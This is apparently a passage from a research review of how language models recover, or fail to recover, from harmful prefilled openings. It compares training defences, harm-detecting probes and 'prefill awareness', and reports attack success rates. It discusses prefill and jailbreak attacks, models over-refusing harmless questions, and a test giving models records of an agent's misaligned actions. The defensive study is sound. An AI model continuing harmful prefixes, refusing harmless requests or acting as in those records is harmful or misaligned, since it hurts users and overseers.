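Bach and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require examples of recovery. Their earlier intervention on base-favoured tokens required running two models at once, so they tried to build the same change into one model through training.

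Their loss has two parts. One makes the model imitate a *teacher*, whose scores combine those of the safety-trained model and the base model:

$$\text{teacher} = 1.2 \times \text{trained} - 0.2 \times \text{base}$$

This makes the difference from safety training a fifth larger. The other part applies to harmful answers and, at each position, penalises the squared scores of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly compared with the trained model. The training used 330 harmful requests with answers, and mathematics problems on which the model imitated the teacher.

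The squared penalty is a questionable choice because it pulls token scores towards zero, which raises any that are already negative. Zero also has no special meaning for these scores, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In practice the method still reduced harmful continuations after a compliant opening, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Before | After |
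|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Bach and colleagues compared the method directly with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples on Llama 2. The recovery examples reduced the rate to 0.8% and the new method reduced it to 0.5%, which is hardly an improvement. Llama 2 was also the easiest of the four models to protect, so the comparison would be more informative on Qwen 2.5, which still failed almost half the time.

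The method also made Qwen 3 respond safely more often to prefilled harmful requests. Of 384 responses, 196 were safe and contained explicit reasoning about safety, up from 9, and another 125 were safe without such reasoning, up from 6. So the penalty does more than suppress particular words, at least in this model.

### Deciding before answering

All these methods try to extend safety training beyond the opening of a response. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, argue instead that if the first tokens largely determine the rest of a response, developers should use those tokens for an explicit safety decision. Their models first assess the user's goal, then write a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply.

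An earlier method, *SAFER* (2025), used preference training to teach the model to make a similar judgement before answering. Some of its training examples contained the beginning of a wrong judgement followed by a corrected one, so the model practised recovering before it started to answer.

Ma and colleagues focused mainly on conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. Because they knew which conversations were harmful, they could assign the reward with a simple rule. The model received a reward of 1 if its final decision matched the type of conversation and it wrote a reply, and 0 otherwise. In a second version, a separate model judged the reply, and the trained model could also choose to redirect the user safely.

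Across five safety benchmarks, the simple rule raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. With the judge, the shares were 92.9% for Llama and 87.6% for Qwen. Both versions beat nearly every alternative that the researchers trained on the same conversations. However, the Llama model trained with the simple rule responded safely to only 58.5% of attacks written by people, up from 38.0%.

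To test whether the written decision controlled the reply, the researchers replaced it. When they inserted a decision to refuse, even models without the new training always replied safely. When they inserted a decision to comply, those models became much less safe, but the models with the new training remained much safer than them. The training had therefore affected the reply directly, as well as through the decision.

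This protection weakened once a harmful reply had begun. The researchers inserted a decision to refuse, followed by the first tokens of a harmful reply. A handful of these harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model held up well at first, then declined gradually as more tokens were inserted. The trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version, and no better when the harmful opening was longer.

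Ma and colleagues accept this limit because their method is meant for users who control only their own messages. For such users, lowering the start rate can reduce violations as effectively as lowering the continuation rate. Deciding early whether to answer can stop a harmful answer before it reveals anything, but recovery training helps when that decision is wrong. A second chance to refuse would be useful against the attacks that still succeeded against ShallowDefend.

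### False alarms and lost usefulness

A model that can refuse at any point also has more chances to refuse by mistake. If it has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistaken refusal at each token of a harmless answer, it will interrupt about 5% of 500-token answers. If the chance is one in 1,000, it will interrupt about 39%.

After DeRTa, Llama-3-70B refused 64.0% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 18.8% after ordinary safety training. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 18.0% on the remaining questions, but the average rate of harmful answers in the six attack tests rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The drop in refusals might also be smaller on borderline questions from another source.

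Deciding early can also cause unnecessary refusals. With the simple rule, ShallowDefend raised refusals on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On XSB, another test of unnecessary refusals, both models refused more than half of the questions. These models write their decision before the reply, so refusals spread throughout the answer can't explain the increase.

The other methods report smaller costs, but mostly on tests that would reveal few false alarms.

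| Method | Model | Test of usefulness | Before or without | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Wins against an older OpenAI model | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| DeRTa | Llama-3-70B | Average of three benchmarks | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Reset token | Gemma-2-2B | Conversation score out of 10 | 5.20 | 4.96 |
| Reset token | Llama-3-8B | Conversation score out of 10 | 6.68 | 7.12 |
| BSAFE | Gemma 2 9B | School mathematics | 66.4% | 66.6% |
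| Backtracking with reinforcement learning | Gemma 2 9B | General knowledge | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| Bach and colleagues' penalty | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| ShallowDefend, simple rule | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Conversation score out of 10 | 6.20 | 5.86 |

DeRTa's average score dropped by only half a point while its refusals of harmless questions more than tripled, so such scores can miss a large rise in unnecessary refusals. Similarly, the models with a reset token almost never used it outside the safety tests, but questions about mathematics and writing rarely resemble harmful requests. A better test would use harmless questions that do, such as a nurse asking about a dangerous dose.

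Benchmarks can also miss a decline in the quality of ordinary answers. BSAFE's mathematics scores hardly changed, but when Sel, Keshava and colleagues trained a model on data made in the same way, a judge preferred its answers to an ordinary model's only 28.2% of the time. They blamed the generic, lower-quality answers in the training data. When they instead used new data based on the model's own good answers, the figure was 49.4%, so the decline came from the examples, not the ability to backtrack.

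Some of these side effects may also come from preference training in general. *Suan* (2026) tested eight language models and found that standard methods of direct preference training often lead to excessive refusals and less useful answers. To measure the side effects of recovery training alone, researchers need a comparison model with the same kind and amount of ordinary safety training, as in the reset-token experiments.

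Developers can limit these side effects by adjusting the mix of training data. Zhang, Chi and colleagues used about nine ordinary examples for every safety example, because in early trials equal numbers made the model much less helpful without making it meaningfully safer. Ma and colleagues found that training on a larger share of harmful conversations improved resistance to human attackers but sharply increased unnecessary refusals. RECAP addresses such refusals more directly by training the model to recover from overcautious openings in its responses to harmless requests.

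The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the model does next. If it refuses, the user gets no answer, but if it deletes its text and then answers the question properly, the user may lose only a second. Methods that delete text can therefore tolerate more false alarms, as long as training also teaches the model to give a useful answer after an unnecessary deletion.

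## Whether trained recovery extends to unseen prefixes

Most tests of recovery training use harmful openings much like those in the training data. Qi and colleagues, for example, measured recovery only at depths within their training range. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) matches the two even more closely, using a single procedure to create the flawed openings for both training and evaluation. For harmful requests, every opening starts with the same sentence, and the same small model continues it. A model could pass this test by learning to reject that sentence, or that small model's way of reasoning, and still continue other harmful text.

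### What can be new about a prefix

An unseen prefix may simply be longer than any in training. Harmful text may also come after a safe beginning, where training never placed it. A different author may have written the prefix, in a different style. In ordinary use, the tested model writes the prefix itself, so on-policy prefixes are the most important case. A prefix may also concern a kind of harm that training left out, use another language or a format such as program code, or express the harm less openly.

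Much of the evidence on on-policy prefixes comes from *Self-ReSET*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote *Any-Depth Alignment*. They trained reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning and compared them with models trained on supplied openings. The table covers only models trained on supplied prefixes at the start of a response. "Untested" means no study covered here isolated that change.

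| What is new | In the answer | In the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | Zhang and colleagues: Gemma-2-9B refused 47–61% of the time at five times the training depth | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues: safe answers from three models fell by at most 5 points beyond 500 tokens |
| Later position | Lyu and colleagues: three models continued harmfully 17–24% of the time, against 4–14% at the start | Untested |
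| Another model as author | Tested only together with greater length | Peng and colleagues: Qwen3-4B gave 99.7% safe answers |
| The tested model as author | Indirect evidence only | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues: three models gave 15–41% safe answers |
| Less obvious harm | Untested | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues: two models gave 2–11% safe answers |
| Another topic | Untested | Untested |
| Another language | Untested | Untested |
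| Another format | Untested | Untested |

### Longer prefixes

Zhang and colleagues tested long prefixes on released chat models, including two that had received Qi and colleagues' recovery training. With 500-token prefixes, the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused after 47% of the HEx-PHI prefixes and 56% to 61% of those from the other three benchmarks. The unmodified Gemma refused after 0% to 1.3%.

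The model still recovered about half the time when it was about 500 tokens into a harmful response, although its training had covered only about the first 100. The test prefixes were also written by a GPT model that had not written the training prefixes. The model refused 12.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 14.0% before the training, so a general increase in refusals does not explain the recovery.

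Refusals kept falling as the harmful prefix got longer. The recovery-trained Gemma refused about 90% of the time at 100 tokens. For recovery-trained models in general, the paper reports about 40% at 500 tokens. That is lower than Gemma's result on any of the four benchmarks, so the recovery-trained Llama 2 probably refused less often than Gemma.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only moves the failure point, leading to an arms race in which developers train to a certain depth and attackers supply a longer prefix. This is a fair warning to developers, since a defence that fails half the time offers little protection against a determined attacker. It is less convincing as an account of what the model learned, because a model that had learned to refuse only within the first 100 tokens should have behaved like the unmodified model at 500 tokens, and this one did not.

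Results from chains of thought also suggest that the range of prefix lengths used in training doesn't set the limit on recovery. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reproduced Peng and colleagues' RECAP training with flawed openings 500 words long. They had three trained models continue from unsafe reasoning of various lengths. As the unsafe reasoning grew from 50 to 500 tokens, the share of safe answers fell by 19 to 27 percentage points. Between 500 tokens and the full chain of thought, it fell by at most another 5. Most of the decline came at lengths shorter than those in training, which suggests that more harmful text in itself makes recovery harder.

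Training on longer prefixes may not solve this. Peng and colleagues trained on prefixes of 100 to 700 words. Safety generally improved up to 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined, perhaps because the model relied too much on the supplied reasoning.

Research on math problems offers a limited comparison. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first part of a correct solution to a hard problem and used reinforcement learning to reward them for finishing it. In one experiment, all the training prefixes fell within a fixed range of lengths. Accuracy improved first with prefixes near that range, then with shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix. When the training prefixes were all very long, accuracy without a prefix took longer to improve, but the improvement was measurable after 800 training steps.

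What a model learns at one prefix length can therefore spread to others. Here it spread from longer prefixes to shorter ones, whereas the safety failures appear as prefixes get longer. The mathematical prefixes were also correct, so the model was usually right to follow them. On one problem, however, it gradually stopped using a theorem that many of the prefixes mentioned, and this change carried over to its answers without a prefix. That is closer to recovery, but it is only one example.

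Recovery can also disappear within the range that the training covered. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. After only 50 steps, its refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. A company that adapts a model to a harmless task could unintentionally remove most of the model's ability to recover, and tests that use only ordinary requests might not reveal the loss.

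### Harmful text after a safe beginning

Lyu and colleagues produced three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat to test whether training could stop models from continuing harmful text that follows a safe beginning. They trained one on ordinary refusals and another on refusals that followed 50 harmful tokens at the start of the response, much as in Qi and colleagues' method.

In the remaining version, the 50 harmful tokens could interrupt a refusal at any point. For each example, the procedure compared 32 positions, chose the one where the current model most favoured a harmful continuation, and trained the model to refuse from there. The researchers repeated the last two kinds of training on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the percentage of continuations on HEx-PHI that were harmful after 50 and 100 harmful tokens.

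| Model | Training | At the start, 50 | At the start, 100 | Later, 50 | Later, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary refusals | 80.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Start only | 9.0 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | All positions | 11.0 | 21.2 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Start only | 4.2 | 29.0 | 23.7 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All positions | 4.2 | 23.1 | 2.5 | 10.4 |
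| Gemma-2-9B | Start only | 13.5 | 22.6 | 17.0 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | All positions | 18.1 | 29.2 | 2.1 | 6.6 |

Training at the start greatly reduced harmful continuations at later positions but did not eliminate them. After 50 harmful tokens at a later position, Llama 2's rate of harmful continuations fell from 80.4% to 22.3%, although the training included no examples of that kind. Lyu and colleagues say that this training transfers poorly to later positions, which seems too harsh.

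Training across positions reduced the later failures much further, but it did not help consistently when the harmful text came at the start. Gemma did worse there at every length tested. After 25 harmful tokens, it continued harmfully 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% after start-only training. This is probably because the procedure drew positions from the whole length of a refusal, so few examples put the harmful text at the very beginning. Mixing both kinds of example might avoid this loss, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

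The low failure rates at later positions may also overstate what the model learned. In these examples, the harmful passage followed the beginning of a refusal, and the model's target was that same refusal, so it could succeed by repeating words already in its context. When the harmful text came at the start of a response, the model had nothing to repeat, and the failure rate in the two Llama models still at least roughly doubled as that text grew from 50 to 100 tokens.

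A better test would put the harmful passage after helpful text, as in an answer that begins with legitimate advice and then becomes harmful. The backtracking methods trained on responses like this and handled them well, but their tests inserted harmful passages in much the same way as their training data.

Harmful text can also come from an earlier turn of the conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training that uses conversations with violations in previous turns and teaches the model to refuse further harmful requests. This training is useful, but the model decides whether to refuse at the start of a new turn, when refusing is easiest, so it may not help a model that is already partway through a harmful answer.

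### Prefixes from another model

Changing which model writes the openings seems to hurt recovery much less, at least in chains of thought. In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues trained on openings from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested on openings from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The two Qwen models might share a style, but Qwen3-4B did exactly as well on the test after training on a small Llama model's openings as after training on Qwen openings.

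This is good evidence that RECAP doesn't just teach a model to recognise one author. But the test openings were 200 words long, while the training openings were 500, which made the test easier in that respect. All the openings also came from language models that were reasoning openly about how to comply. Openings from a hesitant person, or from a model with an unusual style, might be quite different.

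Setlur and colleagues found similar flexibility in mathematics. A Llama model learned about as much from partial solutions written by Qwen as from those written by the original Llama model.

### Prefixes from the model itself

*Self-ReSET* trains a model on its own failures. While the model reasons about a request, a separate safety classifier labels each token by whether the text so far has become unsafe. If it flags two tokens in a row, the system cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores the truncated text as a prefix. The model later continues from that prefix and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. The system keeps only the 256 most recent failures, so the training prefixes change as the model changes.

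Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with their reproduction of RECAP. They took unsafe reasoning that the models had produced in response to disguised harmful requests, and supplied either the first 50 tokens or all of it. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | Reasoning supplied | No added training | Ordinary | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
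|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 50 tokens | 13.7 | 31.3 | 38.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen, 7B | All | 8.4 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 39.7 |
| Llama, 8B | 50 tokens | 17.9 | 52.8 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama, 8B | All | 13.0 | 22.0 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 tokens | 7.5 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 2.8 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

The RECAP models did far worse here than in Peng and colleagues' tests, where RECAP gave safe answers at least about 98% of the time. The model's own text may not have caused the whole difference, because Peng and colleagues used direct harmful requests, while the requests here had a disguised purpose. A rival team's reproduction of RECAP also may not match the original.

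The prefixes may not be strictly on-policy either. For each of the three models, the percentages fit a single set of prefixes (131 for the smaller Qwen, 123 for Llama and 106 for Qwen3), so all four versions of a model probably continued the same text. The version without added training likely wrote that text. It should be close to what the trained versions would write, but they might no longer produce it themselves. Self-ReSET also did best in a separate measurement of how often unsafe reasoning still ended in a safe answer when each version reasoned freely.

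The paper attributes the method's advantage to learning from the model's own mistakes, but the RECAP results complicate this explanation. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote all the openings for the RECAP training, so it trained on its own text, at least at first. If training on its own text were what mattered most, Qwen should have gained the most from RECAP. Instead, after the full unsafe reasoning, RECAP beat ordinary training by 3 points for Qwen and by almost 19 for Llama, which was learning from another model's text.

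Other differences between the methods could explain Self-ReSET's results. Self-ReSET keeps replacing its prefixes, cuts them where the reasoning first becomes unsafe, and uses stored failures whenever it has any, while RECAP adds fixed openings to half the prompts. To test whether it matters that a model wrote the prefixes itself, researchers could run Self-ReSET as usual but train each model to recover from failures that another model had just produced.

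There are still good reasons to expect a model to recover more often from prefixes it didn't write than from its own. If every harmful prefix in training is in a style unlike the model's, the model may learn to refuse in response to the style alone. Its own prefixes lack that style, and they consist of words to which it already assigned high probability, so it tends to continue them with more harmful text.

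Selection also matters, because a model writes its own harmful prefixes mostly in response to requests whose harm it has missed. Suppose that a prefix's style has no effect on recovery, and that the model notices the harm in 95% of harmful requests. For these, it starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses and would recover from 90% of harmful prefixes. For the other 5%, it starts a harmful answer half the time and recovers from only 10% of harmful prefixes. If an experimenter adds a borrowed harmful prefix to every request, the model recovers 86% of the time. But about 96% of the harmful answers it starts itself are responses to the requests it misjudges, so it recovers from only 13% of its own prefixes.

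This may be why supervised backtracking removed most of the harm after inserted text but left many of the harmful answers that models began themselves. Results from attacks on recovery-trained models are consistent with that explanation. Zhang and colleagues used one attack that pushes the model to open with agreement and three that reword the request. Recovery training reduced the first attack's success rate against Gemma from 56% to 18%. The success rates of the other three changed less, from 92% to 94%, 70% to 60%, and 88% to 78%. Llama 2 improved much more, with the average over all four attacks falling from 47% to 12%, so the weakness isn't universal. These attacks also change the request, so they test recovery only indirectly.

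*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related problem outside safety. Models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when someone presents it as outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average "blind spot" of 64.5% across 14 models that don't write a chain of thought. Adding a word such as "However" after the error could prompt a correction, so the models had the ability to correct it but did not use it.

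Since the errors were identical, this result is mainly about where the text appears, not who wrote it. A prefix the model didn't write also appears in the model's own turn, so the blind spot should affect it too. The blind spot helps explain why models continue harmful text supplied to them, but not why they would continue their own more readily.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares the two sources of training text in a different setting, where one small model learns safe behaviour from another. A student trained on text the teacher had written could end up less robust than after ordinary safety training. Having the teacher guide the student on prefixes the student wrote avoids the mismatch between the training text and the student's own output. The experiment concerns safety in general, but it supports the view that training on text a model didn't write can miss the situations the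 model gets into.

### Topics, languages and formats

The tests of recovery use requests that were not in the training data, but those requests may involve the same kinds of harm. For example, a model trained on requests about weapons and fraud may be tested on new requests about weapons and fraud. To test recovery on a new kind of harm, researchers could leave one of HEx-PHI's categories out of training and test only on that category.

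Whether trained recovery extends to other languages is just as uncertain, and Peng and colleagues name multilingual settings as future work. A test in another language would need a judge that can read that language, since a search for English refusal phrases would count every French refusal as a failure.

Two studies tested unfamiliar formats, but in requests rather than prefixes. Peng and colleagues disguised harmful requests as programming tasks in three ways. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 79% to 85% of them safely after RECAP, 52% to 63% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 16% to 30% without either. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on harmful prefixes alone did not improve safety on requests written as programming tasks. The two studies used different models and training methods, and neither gave the model the beginning of a harmful program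 to continue.

### Harm, position or surface cues

There are three plausible explanations for why a model recovers from some unseen prefixes but not others. It may have learned a general notion of harm, which a long harmful prefix can override. It may have learned to refuse only within a certain range of positions in the response. Or it may have learned to refuse after surface cues, such as an eager promise to help, that happened to precede refusals in training.

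The explanation that recovery is limited to a fixed range of positions fits the evidence worst. In Gemma, recovery extended well past the training depth, and in the RECAP models, most of the decline in recovery occurred within the training length. A fixed range may still play some part, since start-only training worked less well at later positions.

It is harder to rule out that models rely on surface cues, such as obvious signs of harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested two models on reasoning that moves gradually from harmless steps towards a harmful goal. The models gave safe answers only 2.0% and 10.5% of the time with RECAP, and 23.5% and 37.0% with Self-ReSET. Models that rely on surface cues should fail this test, but a model with a real, imperfect notion of harm might fail too, because the harm is harder to see.

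The training data may have contributed. The classifier that collects prefixes for Self-ReSET missed about 35% of those that GPT-4o judged unsafe. If it misses the subtle cases most often, the model gets little training in recovering from them.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by training a model on short harmful prefixes in one style, all at the start of the response, and then testing it on prefixes that differ in length, style or position, one feature at a time.

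| Test | Notion of harm | Position range | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same harmful passage, moved from token 50 to token 500 by harmless text before it | Recovers | Continues | Recovers |
| The same harmful content at token 50, in a new style | Recovers | Recovers | Continues |
| A harmless request and answer in the training style | Continues | Continues | Refuses |

The harmless text in the first test should not be a refusal, or the model could return to it. Another test would end every prefix at token 500 but vary how much of it is harmful. If recovery fell only as the harmful part grew, the cause would be the amount of harmful text rather than its position. Running the same tests on the model before recovery training would show which prefixes were already hard to abandon. The tests could also be repeated with harmful text the model wrote itself, to see whether the results apply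 to failures in ordinary use.

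## Whether models register that a response is harmful or not their own

A model might continue a harmful answer because its internal computation doesn't distinguish that answer from a harmless one. Or it might distinguish the two without the difference affecting its choice of the next token. Researchers have looked for such a signal inside models and have also asked models about text already in their turn. The results raise a problem for prefix tests, because a model that stops when it detects someone else's writing may not stop after a harmful start of its own.

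### A harm signal where a turn begins

As a language model processes a token, each layer computes a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that summarises the token and the text before it. A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train probes on labelled examples to find out what information the hidden states contain.

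Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful responses from the hidden state at the *assistant header*, the few tokens that chat software inserts to mark the start of the model's turn. Safety training acts mainly at this point, so information about harm might be concentrated there. The header normally appears once per reply, but the researchers also inserted it partway through responses and read the hidden state there.

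The probes were trained on about 30,000 responses, two-thirds of them harmless, with readings taken every 25 tokens up to a depth of 500. On separate responses, the header probes were right more than 99.5% of the time in every model family tested. A probe that always answered "harmless" would have been right about 67% of the time. Probes that read the last ordinary token of the response were much less accurate.

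In Llama-3.1-8B, the header states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped heavily just after the user's message and separated as the response grew, so the probe must be using the response as well as the request. At the last ordinary token, by contrast, the two groups became harder to separate with depth.

The probes could have scored well partly by recognising the style of the altered GPT model that wrote the test prefixes. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful training examples came from that same model, while the harmless ones came from two public datasets. Tests in which the models wrote their own harmful answers are a better check, and the probes also did well on those.

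### Two defences that use the signal

The *Any-Depth Alignment* method offers two ways to stop a harmful response partway through. In the *look-ahead* defence, the system pauses at regular intervals, adds the header to a copy of the text so far and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal to the user and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original response. The *classifier* defence also adds the header to a copy, but applies the probe to the hidden state instead of generating text.

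The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, with the separate safety classifier Granite Guardian for comparison. The attack figures are averages over four ways of altering a harmful request.

| Test | No defence | Look-ahead | Classifier | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 500 harmful tokens: stopped | 0.4% | 90.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| HEx-PHI, 500 harmful tokens: stopped | 1.3% | 79.2% | 99.7% | 95.6% |
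| Altered AdvBench requests: attack succeeded | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| XSTest, harmless questions: refused or flagged | 14.0% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 8.6% |

The classifier stopped nearly all harmful prefixes at depths up to 2,500 tokens in every open-weight model tested, although its training examples ended at 500 tokens. Refusals learned through recovery training faded well before 2,500 tokens. The look-ahead's effectiveness depended much more on the model. It worked on Claude Sonnet 4, where the researchers added an extra assistant turn because they had no access to the model's hidden states. This raised refusals to at least 90% at every depth on all four benchmarks.

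Repeated checks can produce many false alarms, as can repeated chances to refuse, but the classifier raised few on Gemma's responses. It flagged 1.8% of responses on one set of reasoning puzzles and at most 0.3% on six other ordinary benchmarks. On one of those six, a general-knowledge test, Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 13.2%.

On XSTest, the 14.0% without a defence is the rate of Gemma's own refusals, while the other columns show the rate of alarms raised by the added checks. Adding the classifier would therefore leave Gemma's unnecessary refusals at 14.0% or slightly above, rather than reduce them to 0.4%.

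The classifier also adds little computation, because it reuses what the model has already computed. A check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the response's length, whereas a separate safety model needed nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token response. However, the classifier requires access to hidden states, and the user may see some harmful text before a check stops the response. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove the checks.

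After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the classifier still stopped more than 99% of responses with 100-token harmful prefixes, but the success rate of one attack that rewrites the request rose from 2% to as much as 50% on Gemma. The classifier still recognised text from the altered GPT model but did not flag many of Gemma's own answers, as one would expect if it relied partly on style. However, some of these answers may have been harmless, since the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever no check flagged the response.

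### Why a model may not use a signal that a probe can read

A probe learns from labels which parts of the hidden state to use, but nothing guarantees that the model uses those parts to choose its next token. A simplified case shows how the two can come apart. Let the hidden state be $h = h_0 + s\,u$, where $s$ is the strength of the harm signal and $u$ is its direction. If the model's score for starting a refusal is a weighted sum of the hidden state, with weights $w$, then

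$$w \cdot h = w \cdot h_0 + s\,(w \cdot u)$$

When $w \cdot u$ is zero, even a strong harm signal has no effect on the refusal score, but a probe with weights along $u$ could still read the signal perfectly.

The look-ahead is better evidence that the model uses its information about harm, because the model itself has to produce the refusal. On Ministral-8B, altered AdvBench requests succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 60% with the look-ahead and 2% with the classifier. The gap between the two defences shows that the model often failed to refuse at the header even though information about harm was available there. A small DeepSeek reasoning model showed the same pattern with long harmful prefixes.

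Zhang and colleagues also examined internal features of Gemma 2 that earlier analysis had linked to refusal. In their example, these features were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted header. This suggests that the header connects information about harm to the decision to refuse, and that the connection is weak in the middle of an answer. However, this is only one example, and the tool used to identify the features was trained on the base model, not the chat model.

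A refusal in the look-ahead doesn't prove that the model reacted to the harmful response, because the user's harmful request is still in the context and a new header gives the model another chance to refuse that request. Researchers could separate these explanations by placing a harmful response after a harmless request and checking whether the look-ahead still produces a refusal.

Changing a signal and observing the effect tests more directly whether a model uses it. When Yong and Bach raised the perceived-harm signal in a reasoning model, the model refused more often. At least one model's behaviour therefore depends on such a signal, although the signal may be too weak during an ordinary harmful answer to change the outcome.

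### Noticing inserted text

A model could also stop because it detects that it didn't write the prefix. Wang and colleagues use the term *prefill awareness* for a model's ability to distinguish inserted or edited text from its own output. Harmful prefixes are a poor test of this ability, because a model that rejects one may be reacting only to the harm.

The researchers therefore used 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions it always answered the same way, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that argued for the option the model normally rejected. This text was either unfinished reasoning, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. In the main tests, the tested model had written the text itself when told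 to argue for a particular option.

*Resistance* means that the model ends up not endorsing the option that the inserted text favours. *Detection* means that, when asked afterwards, the model says some of its earlier text was not its own. To stop a model from scoring well by disowning everything, Wang and colleagues used balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of inserted text disowned} + \text{share of own text accepted})$$

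Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% at detecting inserted reasoning, where guessing would score 50%. It accepted all of its own text, so it must have identified about 35% of the insertions as not its own. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none.

Detection and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08 across the combinations of model, type of insertion and direction of argument, so conditions with high detection did not tend to have high resistance. The two could still be related within a single model. For inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 both detected and resisted about 24% of insertions, compared with the 17% expected if the two were independent. In another 25% of cases, it returned to its usual preference but still said it had written all the text.

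By contrast, when the inserted text was the opening of an answer, Opus 4.5 disowned it but followed it anyway in 28% of cases, and resisted it without disowning it in 12%. Disowning an opening therefore doesn't ensure that a model will abandon it.

### What models react to

Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. This raised the odds of detection almost fivefold for Opus 4.5 and nearly sixfold for Sonnet 4.5, but hardly changed resistance. They also reversed the argument. The odds that Opus 4.5 would resist were about 32 times as high when the text opposed its preference as when it supported it, but the odds of detection were less than twice as high. For the Claude models, detection clearly depended mainly on style and resistance on disagreement. The pattern was not clear for Gemini 3 Flash, whose detection depended on the argument and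 not on the style.

Imitating a model's normal style made detection much harder. When the researchers showed Opus 4.5 five of its ordinary responses before it wrote the text for insertion, its detection of inserted reasoning fell from 34% to 6%. Sonnet 4.5's detection fell from 89% to 4%. Gemma 3 27B usually failed to detect insertions, but it detected 96% of those rewritten in cutesy internet slang.

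The wording of the question also mattered. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it detected about 95% of inserted reasoning. It often pointed to a visible tag that marked the text as thinking, which the researchers used only because Claude's public interface did not let them insert text into its real chain of thought. The tag can't fully explain the detection, because imitating the model's style greatly reduced detection even with the same kind of tag in place. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B even more help, telling it that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and listing signs to look for. Results under such instructions show what a model can detect when prompted, which may be much more than it detects in an ordinary prefix test.

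The most relevant test for safety used 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy in telling inserted text from its own fell to 52.7%, which means it disowned inserted text only about 5 percentage points more often than its own. When it changed course, it typically attributed the earlier text to overthinking or a leading question, and almost never to another author. At least in this test, its strong resistance came from the content of the inserted text, not from noticing the insertion.

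### Disowning records of misaligned actions

Wang and colleagues also questioned models after the misalignment-continuation evaluation, in which each model received a record of an agent's misaligned actions as if they were its own. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 said the earlier messages were not its own. Many models rarely continued the misaligned actions, and prefill awareness is one possible reason.

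Suppose a model stops after 95% of the records it identifies as not its own and 50% of those it identifies as its own. If it identifies 88% of the test records as not its own, it will stop in about 90% of tests. If it always identifies its real actions as its own, it will stop only half the time after going wrong in ordinary use, so developers who relied on the test would greatly overestimate its ability to recover.

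The 88% figure doesn't show that this happens. Wang and colleagues could not check whether Opus 4.5 would also deny producing misaligned records that were really its own, because it so rarely behaves this way that they had none. A model might answer "not me" to any record of bad behaviour because the behaviour conflicts with how training has taught it to describe itself.

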